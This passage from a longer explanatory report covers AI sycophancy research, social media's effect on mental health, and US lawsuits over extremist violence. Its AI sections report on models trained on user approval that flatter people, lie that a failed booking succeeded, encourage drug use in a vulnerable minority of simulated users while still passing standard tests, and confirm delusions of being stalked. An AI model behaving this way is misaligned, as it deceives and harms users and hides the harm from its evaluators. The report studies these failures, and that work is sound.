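However, agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded whether each user's claim deserved agreement. It used the same Anthropic dataset and two others. In the Anthropic dataset, raters preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with ties making up the rest. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the example above. The figure was also 59% in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing models, but only 52% in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

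Much of this preference was justified, because it often appeared where the user was right. Where the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters picked the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models. They did not train any models on the ratings, though, and the table above shows how much training can amplify a modest preference.

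Developers now often use a language model as the rater, and its grading instructions may also encourage sycophancy. In a second experiment, the Meta team picked 20 admirable-sounding values that seemed likely to have this effect, and had a model write grading instructions for each. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small model trained with such instructions wrongly agreed in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. The gap was modest but had grown at every checkpoint.

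### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests missed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like them. Much depends on how the signals are weighted, as with Facebook's feed. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while a signal based on user ratings scores the flattering reply 0.5 higher. The flattering reply gets the higher total score if the user-rating signal has more than 0.6 times the weight of the main signal.

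The April update added a signal of this second kind, built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the ratings.

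Three kinds of check could have stopped the release.

| Check | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good | No test for release tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | It recorded ratings, preferences and usage, with too little detail on sycophancy |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off | Some worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |

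OpenAI relied on the A/B test results despite its testers' unease. Those results were weaker evidence than they looked, because one of the measures was thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just trained the model to earn. A good result on that measure showed that the training had worked, as expected.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

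In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its second, it said that problems of personality and honesty could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, run a trial phase with volunteers, give more weight to expert testers' judgement, and publish the known limitations of each update.

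OpenAI corrected its mistake much faster than Facebook ever did, though OpenAI's task was easier because it could go back to a working older model. The company reversed the update itself after users complained, and no court had to decide whether four days of sycophantic responses had injured anyone. (The lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots are separate.) But OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the release, which a plaintiff could use to argue carelessness.

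### Training on simulated audiences

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of training on approval alone can be isolated in experiments but not in its update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, rated each conversation positive or negative, and retrained the model on those ratings. Other language models played the users, with instructions about what to reward.

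Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, users who were told about the error tended to give bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use in people who wanted encouragement.

Few real patients would reward that, so the team made most of the simulated users sensible. Even when only 2% of them rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise that group from hints in their background descriptions, and it treated everyone else properly. This happened even when the descriptions did not directly call these users gullible. The trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users can hide a great deal of harm to a small group, which is a serious weakness of the kind of testing OpenAI relied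 on.

The fixes worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even until they made up 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's test scores. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking at all.

Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, which they designed to reward bad behaviour. Their experiment shows that this kind of training can produce a model that finds and exploits such users if they exist, but it doesn't show how many there are. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had been like this, that would have been ten million people.

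El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated readers compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the versions the readers preferred. In the more elaborate method, shown below, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. Another language model then checked the texts for problems.

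| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

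Nine of the ten rates rose, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. The best-known figure from the paper, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, refers to Qwen's rate rising from 1.7% to 4.8%. Most of the other increases were a few percentage points or less. One trained model described a phone-style protective case for a watch as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another text gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

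The results do not fully match the bargain between honesty and success that the title suggests. Training often made the models more deceptive, but they did not always need deception to win. After training, Llama's social media posts won more readers and contained less disinformation, while Qwen's sales pitches became less honest and won almost no extra customers. El and Zou checked one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%).

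### What flattering advice does to people

The best evidence on real users comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models requests for personal advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend, although the team got similar results with other human judges.

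Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how the endorsement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. After eight rounds, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger when people only imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict. Neither a warmer tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI made a difference to these judgements.

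People rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9 to 15% higher and trusted it more, and some called it objective. They were also 13% more inclined to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues also read the letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who used the critical chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the flattering one. The share who did neither doubled, from 25% to 50%. That is a relative risk of 2, which gives a probability of causation of 50%, just short of what a plaintiff needs. This effect is far larger than most of those in the experiments on feeds, but the law does not compensate people for not receiving an apology.

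The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. The team also measured intentions straight afterwards and did not follow up to see whether people reconciled.

### Ratings and disempowerment in Claude conversations

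Experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Sharma, who led the project, then worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the team used Claude models to read the conversations and grade whether they could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions and actions. The team calls this "disempowerment potential" because a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next.

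A severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 a day. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Claude endorsed what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. For instance, it replied "CONFIRMED" to people who thought that relatives or government agencies were stalking them.

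In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's guidance in a way that did not fit their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it.

The team then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average where users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret. Users cannot mark down a harm they have not noticed, such as having just become convinced of something false.

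A company that trained directly on these ratings would be rewarding some of the worst conversations. But when Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, the share of such answers changed little. Anthropic had trained the model to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. That seems to have removed most of the preference for disempowering answers without creating a preference against them.

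These rates are rough. In the validation test, the grading model came within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Higher ratings may also reflect real help, since people who want a difficult message written for them are often right to be pleased with it. The share of worrying conversations in the rated sample rose during 2025, but the team could not tell whether the models or the users had changed.

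### Sycophancy in 2026

The problem persists in newer models. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a test of 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the main chatbots in September 2026. Every model offered more considerations in favour of a user's initial leaning than against it. The test found no trend towards more or less sycophancy over time, which counts against the fear that competition for users is making each generation more flattering.

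This measure counts support for the user's leaning as sycophancy even when the leaning was sensible. Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only unwarranted agreement. Across 14 models, the rate on prompts designed to provoke it ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so sycophancy on this stricter definition is not inevitable in chatbots.

The researchers also found that wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, when they put a paragraph describing the user before the question, as chatbots with a memory can do. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference. The users were fictional, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. Still, OpenAI offered more personalisation as one of its remedies in April 2025, and some kinds could make the problem worse.

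### From one user to a society

No study has measured whether flattering chatbots gradually damage a society's judgement. The argument that they do rests on scale and repetition. One company's default settings reach hundreds of millions of people, far more than a friend who always takes your side. Sharma and colleagues argue that the effects on each user can compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. Flattery probably also harms people who don't use chatbots. For example, a user whose chatbot takes their side may never apologise to the person they wronged, and an A/B test of users would not measure that harm.

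Each step is plausible, but the supporting experiments lasted only minutes. People may learn to discount praise that comes too easily, or get a second opinion from someone who knows them. Chatbots can also correct beliefs. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Most use also carries little of this risk. Technical subjects such as software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations.

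There is little evidence on longer use. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversations with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being, but the lack of a benefit is not a harm. Researchers would have to follow people for years to detect a gradual effect on judgement, and preferably assign whole groups of friends or whole towns to different versions of a chatbot.

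## Social media and teenage mental health: how the harm is measured

Facebook opened to US colleges a few at a time between 2004 and 2006, and economists have used the differences in timing to estimate its effect on students' mental health. Other researchers have paid people to give up Facebook or Instagram for a few weeks. Both kinds of study find that social media does a small amount of harm on average. But the participants were college students and adults, so the evidence on younger teenagers is still mostly correlational.

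### Trends and correlations

Young Americans' mental health worsened as social media spread. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites survey figures showing that the number of 18-to-23-year-olds who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018. This national trend can't establish that social media caused the rise, even though the timing fits, because it has no comparison group and much else changed in those ten years.

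Correlational studies compare people who use social media a lot with people who use it less. In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 British and American teenagers. Use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The analysis counted television and games along with social media, and critics replied that the link is stronger for girls and when social media is measured on its own.

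Even a strong correlation would not show that social media use harms teenagers' mental health. Depressed teenagers may turn to their phones more, and a break-up can both make somebody miserable and free up evenings for scrolling. Two experimental studies also checked what a correlational analysis of their own participants would have suggested. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) found that the correlational estimate would have been far larger than the experimental one. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) found errors in unpredictable directions, so a correlation cannot even be used as an upper limit on the effect.

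### Facebook's arrival at US colleges

Braghieri and colleagues matched the dates on which 775 colleges got Facebook with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges whose access did not change. If depression rose from 25% to 28% at the first group and from 25% to 26% at the second, they would attribute two percentage points of the first group's rise to Facebook, because the second group also rose by one point.

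Facebook's arrival worsened college students' mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. On a standard depression questionnaire, that is equivalent to a rise in depression from 25% to 27% of students. The relative risk is 27/25, or 1.08, which implies a probability of about 7% that Facebook caused a given student's depression. Yet under assumptions the economists call relatively strong, Facebook's arrival could account for 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades.

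Because a whole campus got Facebook at once, the estimate includes effects on students who never joined, which is an advantage over experiments on individuals. The results also suggest that the harm came about through social comparison. Effects were larger for students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank.

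Facebook reached selective colleges first, and their students already had worse mental health. This gap could bias the estimate if it was already widening, but not if it was constant. Braghieri and colleagues allowed for steady differences in trend between colleges and got similar results with several other statistical methods.

A more important limitation for claims about engagement is that the early Facebook that Braghieri and colleagues studied had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. The harm they found therefore cannot have come mainly from engagement ranking. Their study cannot show whether a modern feed is more or less harmful than early Facebook was.

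### Paying people to leave

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence of causation. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott and colleagues asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They took the 61% who asked for less than $102, paid a random group of them to deactivate, and let the rest keep using Facebook.

Leaving the platform improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations and freed an hour a day. People spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. The moods they reported in reply to daily text messages also improved, but the change was not statistically significant. About 80% said leaving had been good for them.

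The 2020 experiment was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Allcott and colleagues paid 27% of them to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest to stay away for only the first week. People who left Facebook for all six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than the one-week group. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, but it lost statistical significance when the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they had tested.

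Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram (0.111 standard deviations). That fits the common worry about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and searching through subgroups can turn up a large effect by chance. Among Facebook users, those over 35 gained more from leaving.

People who left Instagram spent all the freed time on other apps, such as TikTok and YouTube. The experiment therefore compares Instagram with those apps, and the effect might have been larger if people had spent that time off their phones. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the experiment, and none of them was under 18.

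### What a small effect means for a population

An improvement of 0.06 standard deviations would move a typical Facebook user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. This is 22% of the effect of an average psychological intervention, such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy. In a large population, even a shift this small can push many people past a threshold for illness.

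Suppose mental health follows a bell curve, the worst-off 10% count as ill, and a product shifts everyone down by the same amount.

| Source of the estimate | Effect in standard deviations | Share who are ill | Extra cases per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, adults, 2020 | 0.041 | 10.7% | 7,000 |
| Facebook, adults, 2020 | 0.060 | 11.1% | 11,000 |
| Facebook at colleges, 2004–2006 | 0.085 | 11.6% | 16,000 |
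| Facebook, adults, 2018 | 0.09 | 11.7% | 17,000 |
| Instagram, women aged 18–24, 2020 | 0.111 | 12.1% | 21,000 |

The last row nearly matches the earlier example of one million teenagers, in which a product made 20,000 people ill and none could prove it. These figures are illustrative because the experiments measured mood over a few weeks and included no diagnoses.

### Australia's under-16 ban

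Since 10 December 2025 Australia has required platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. If the platforms complied, researchers could see what happens when a whole age group leaves them at the same time.

Many children still have social media accounts despite the ban. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and about three months after it began (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The most common reason children gave for still having one was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. A third of parents did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks, up from under a quarter before the ban.

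The survey found no change in sleep, self-esteem, distress or well-being, but it could have missed a real effect. If losing an account improved a child's mental health by 0.1 standard deviations, a ten-percentage-point fall in ownership would improve the average by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16, in a sample of 408. They found no clear difference in social media use at the cut-off. But they had chosen their sample size to detect a fall in daily use from 90% to 45%, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16.

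Little had changed by July 2026. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey in which 105 of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 had kept or opened an account since the ban. They used social media about as much each day as a group surveyed in 2024.

A weakly enforced ban can leave the children who comply worse off than they would be with a fully enforced ban or no ban at all. One teenager who had given up Instagram told eSafety, "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out."

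### The collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) measured that feeling in money in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They asked more than 1,000 US college students to put a monetary value on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, using real money and a standard procedure that gives people no reason to exaggerate. They also told the students that a mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up. The table shows the average answers of students who used each app.

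| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| I leave and everyone else stays | Pay me $59 | Pay me $47 |
| I leave, and the other participants are being paid to leave too | Pay me $40 | Pay me $36 |
| Everyone leaves, including me | I would pay $28 | I would pay $10 |

The first and last rows can both be true. If a world without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user, and they would pay $28 to get there, then using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$28. Quitting while everyone else stays is $59 worse, or −$87. Students stay on TikTok because quitting alone would leave them worse off.

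Ordinary demand data show only the gap of $59, which partly reflects students' wish to avoid being left out, a loss that TikTok's own popularity creates. An economist who saw that students refused to leave for less would normally conclude that TikTok was worth $59 to each of them. That inference is correct for products such as most groceries, where people who don't use the product lose nothing when others do. Engagement data have the same limitation, since a company that counts visits cannot tell a student who enjoys the app from one who is afraid of missing something.

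Students' valuations varied around these averages. By their own valuation, about 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off if the app did not exist. Students without a TikTok account would have paid more than users to be rid of it, $67 on average. The middle row of the table suggests that a voluntary pact to quit would be hard to keep, because students still wanted $40 to give up TikTok even when their classmates were leaving too.

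One objection is that the students may just have enjoyed hurting big technology companies. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, and students did not want to pay for everyone to leave those. Another objection is that students did not expect the mass deactivation to happen. On average they gave it about a 45% chance for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely put an even lower value on the app's existence. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that standard measures show a benefit to students and the fuller measure shows a loss.

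The students put a price on an app, which doesn't measure their mental health. Still, the trap suggests a problem with experiments that pay individuals to deactivate. Their friends stay on the app, so the measured effect may be the benefit of leaving minus the unhappiness of missing out. A whole school that left together might gain more. The college study's campus-wide estimate of 0.085 is close to the 0.09 from individuals in 2018, which gives no sign of a large difference, but Facebook had changed a great deal in between.

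### Meta's research on its own users

Meta has studied teenagers with data that outsiders lack. In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published findings from documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed. According to one internal slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.

Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, that some of the research involved just 40 teenagers, and that the research was never meant to establish causes. It added that on 11 of 12 issues, such as loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling said more often that Instagram helped than that it hurt. These are fair points about what the surveys could prove. People often misjudge why they feel bad, and nobody can report how they would have felt without Instagram, but this applies to the girls who said it helped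 as well as to those who said it hurt.

Questions about mood can also miss specific bad experiences. In a 2026 guide for judges, partly funded by a plaintiffs' lawyers' association, Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues distinguish the harm of seeing disturbing material from the harm of being unable to stop scrolling. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who returned to Meta as a consultant, helped design surveys about the first kind of harm. He told the US Senate in 2023 that 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days.

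Béjar contrasted these survey answers with Meta's public figures, which count how often people view posts that break its rules. Meta reported that bullying and harassment made up 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram in late 2021. Both measures can be accurate, because at a rate of 0.05%, a teenager who looks at 300 posts a day would see about one such post a week. Meta said the surveys and the published figures measured different things, and that it had used survey results to design features such as warnings on hurtful comments.

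Project Mercury came closer to testing cause and effect. In 2020 Meta's researchers and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Meta's apps. According to a filing by US school districts that became public in November 2025, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. The districts say the company blamed the result on negative media coverage, which might have led participants to expect to feel better, while some of its own researchers considered the finding valid. Meta's spokesperson said the company stopped the project because the method was flawed.

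The objection about expectations applies to every deactivation study, because people know when they have left Facebook. In the 2020 election experiment, Allcott and colleagues reduced the problem by having the comparison group leave for a week as well, and they still found an improvement. Meta's staff worked on that experiment too, but its terms did not let the company block the results. The experiment doesn't prove that Mercury was sound, but it makes Mercury's result harder to dismiss. Plaintiffs have since used the internal research to argue that Meta knew of the danger, and even a study with weak methods can be strong evidence of what a company knew.

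### Small averages and a vulnerable minority

An average effect of 0.06 standard deviations could mean that everyone is slightly worse off, or that 6% of people are worse off by a full standard deviation and the other 94% are unaffected.

On the bell curve used earlier, the first possibility raises the illness rate from 10% to 11.1%. Under the second, the rate stays at 10% for 94% of people but rises to 39% for the vulnerable 6%, which makes 11.7% overall. The average effect is the same in both cases, but the second produces about 17,000 extra cases per million people instead of 11,000. It also changes the legal position, because the relative risk within the vulnerable group is 3.9 and the probability of causation is 74%. A plaintiff could therefore win if she showed that she belonged to that group.

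There is some evidence for such a group. Braghieri and colleagues found the strongest effects among students judged most susceptible to mental illness based on characteristics such as age and gender. These students also became more likely to be diagnosed with depression, see a therapist or take antidepressants. In a Dutch study from 2020, Ine Beyens and colleagues surveyed 63 teenagers several times a day for a week. After scrolling through social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% worse and 44% no different. The sample was tiny, but the results show how an average can hide harm to some people when others benefit.

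The largest experiment, run in 2020, gives less support to the idea that a minority of users is especially vulnerable. People who started out unhappier did not gain significantly more from leaving the platform than happier people did, and heavy users did not gain significantly more than lighter users. If a vulnerable minority exists, low mood and heavy use may not be enough to identify it.

### Haidt and Odgers

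In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in teenage mental illness after about 2010. He says they deprive teenagers of sleep, concentration and time with friends, and he wants no social media before 16. The psychologist Candice Odgers replied in a review in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had looked for large effects and mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She wrote that studies that follow teenagers over time tend to suggest that those who already have problems use social media more or differently. She also cited research on 72 countries that found no consistent link between the spread of social media and well-being.

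Haidt answered that experiments do show harm, and that the correlations look small partly because researchers average over both sexes and every kind of screen use. He also argued that studies of individuals miss the main effect, because when all of a girl's friends move their social lives online, she loses their company whether or not she has an account. The collective trap experiment supports this argument, at least for college students.

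Odgers and Haidt also disagree about rival explanations for the decline in teenage mental health. Odgers points to economic hardship after 2008, among other causes, and notes that poorer families went on suffering after unemployment fell. Haidt thinks no rival explanation accounts for similar declines in several countries at about the same time.

The best causal studies support Haidt's claim that social media can worsen mental health, but the effects look too small to explain most of the rise. Even the college study's estimate of 24% leaves about three-quarters to other causes. From 2008 to 2022, distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 increased by 0.37 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of people that age by about 17% of that amount, although Allcott and colleagues warn that this does not show Instagram's share of the trend.

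Part of the disagreement is about what to do while the size of the harm is still disputed. Haidt considers age limits a small burden compared with the damage they might prevent. Odgers agrees that platforms need substantial reform, but fears that blaming phones will draw attention and money away from other causes of distress. Trials that assigned whole schools to leave social media together could narrow the disagreement over the size of the harm.

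## Lawsuits over extremist violence: why most were dismissed

Several families of people killed in extremist attacks have sued social media companies in the United States, arguing that feeds ranked by engagement radicalised the killers or spread terrorist propaganda. Any court would recognise the families' injury, but judges have dismissed most of these suits before trial, usually because Section 230 protected the company or because the killer's own decision to attack made the link between the feed and the deaths too indirect.

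### Section 230 and the First Amendment

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy was the publisher of defamatory messages its users had posted, because it screened and edited its message boards. If Prodigy had not moderated the boards, it would have risked liability only for defamation it knew about, so the ruling penalised moderation. Congress responded the next year with Section 230, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided.

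The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the usual test in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2025), a lawsuit over the Charleston church shooting. A company is immune if it runs an online service, the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and the information came from somebody else. Disputes about feeds therefore concern whether recommending a post counts as publishing it, and whether the recommendation is the company's own information.

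The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, can also block claims for damages. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws that restricted content moderation, a Supreme Court majority described selecting and arranging other people's posts as "expressive activity". The remark was not binding, but lower courts have taken it seriously.

Plaintiffs can lose however a court describes a recommendation. Section 230 applies if the recommendation just arranges other people's posts, and the First Amendment may protect it if it is the company's own speech. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a case about the Buffalo supermarket shooting, New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, called this a "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" position for the companies.

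### Taamneh and the indifferent recommender

A gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017, and ISIS claimed responsibility. American relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting terrorism, according to the Free Speech Center's *Twitter v. Taamneh*. They argued that the companies had hosted and recommended ISIS content and done too little to remove it.

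In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the relatives. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* explains that the Anti-Terrorism Act required conscious and culpable participation in the attack, which they had not alleged. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the algorithms appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2023), because they matched any content with whoever was likely to view it. The fact that some users got ISIS videos this way did not turn "passive assistance into active abetting".

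This makes sense for aiding and abetting, which holds people responsible for joining in somebody else's wrong. A company does not join ISIS's campaign when its software recommends ISIS videos on the same basis as cookery videos. But treating all content alike also makes engagement ranking risky, because a system that predicts only whether people will watch something has no basis for holding back propaganda. Victims of such a system can rarely show that the company knowingly helped the attacker.

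*Taamneh* leaves more room for negligence claims, which do not require knowing help. Thomas also limited his remark to the algorithms "as presented here". The case would have been different if there had been evidence that staff deliberately promoted terrorist videos.

In *Gonzalez v. Google*, relatives of people killed in other ISIS attacks sued over YouTube's recommendations. The Knight Institute's *Supreme Court Rules in Two Major Social Media Cases* (2023) recounts that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Section 230 protected Google. The Supreme Court took the case to decide how far Section 230 covers recommendations, but sent it back in light of *Taamneh* without deciding that question.

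### The Charleston church shooting

In June 2015 Dylann Roof, a white supremacist, murdered nine people at Mother Emanuel AME Church in Charleston, South Carolina. The Reverend Clementa Pinckney was among those killed, and his young daughter, known in court as M.P., was at the church during the attack. She sued Meta in 2022 for negligence and for supplying a defective product.

M.P. traced Roof's radicalisation to a 2012 Google search that led him to a white nationalist website. She alleged that Facebook's algorithm then showed him racist posts, because divisive material gets the most engagement, and steered him towards extremist groups, some of which he joined. Shortly before the murders, he added white supremacist symbols to his profile photo.

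All three Fourth Circuit judges agreed that Section 230 barred the claim about his feed. M.P. called the algorithm a dangerous product, but she could not show that it was dangerous without showing that it favoured one kind of content over another. The majority compared Facebook to a newspaper whose editors put the stories that will sell on the front page. The comparison supports treating ranking as publishing, but it does not explain Facebook's immunity, since a newspaper can be sued for printing a libellous letter. The immunity comes from the statute, and the judges said that any change to the statute was up to Congress.

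Judge Allison Rushing dissented on group recommendations, writing that Facebook's "Groups You Should Join" suggestions are its own speech. M.P. had alleged that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of decisions to join extremist groups on the platform. The majority replied that M.P. had not alleged that Roof joined any group because of a recommendation, and it did not decide whether Section 230 covers that feature.

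The majority also held that M.P. would have lost without Section 230, because she had not plausibly linked Roof's use of Facebook to the murders. She had not even alleged how much time he spent there. Rushing thought M.P. had probably alleged enough to get access to Meta's evidence. The company holds the best records of what a killer saw, and plaintiffs whose suits end this early never see them. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025) reported that the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in October 2025, which ended it.

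### The Buffalo supermarket shooting

The Buffalo plaintiffs had much better evidence. On 14 May 2022, 18-year-old Payton Gendron drove more than 200 miles to a supermarket in a mostly Black neighbourhood and killed ten Black people. He had described himself as "a literal addict to my phone". He later told a court that he "believed what I read online and acted out of hate" (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*).

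Survivors and relatives sued Meta, Google, Reddit and others. They alleged that recommendation algorithms had fed Gendron racist and violent material, and that features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and night-time notifications had addicted him and left him isolated and easier to radicalise. They added the addiction claim to avoid Section 230, since a company can switch off notifications at night without reviewing anyone's posts.

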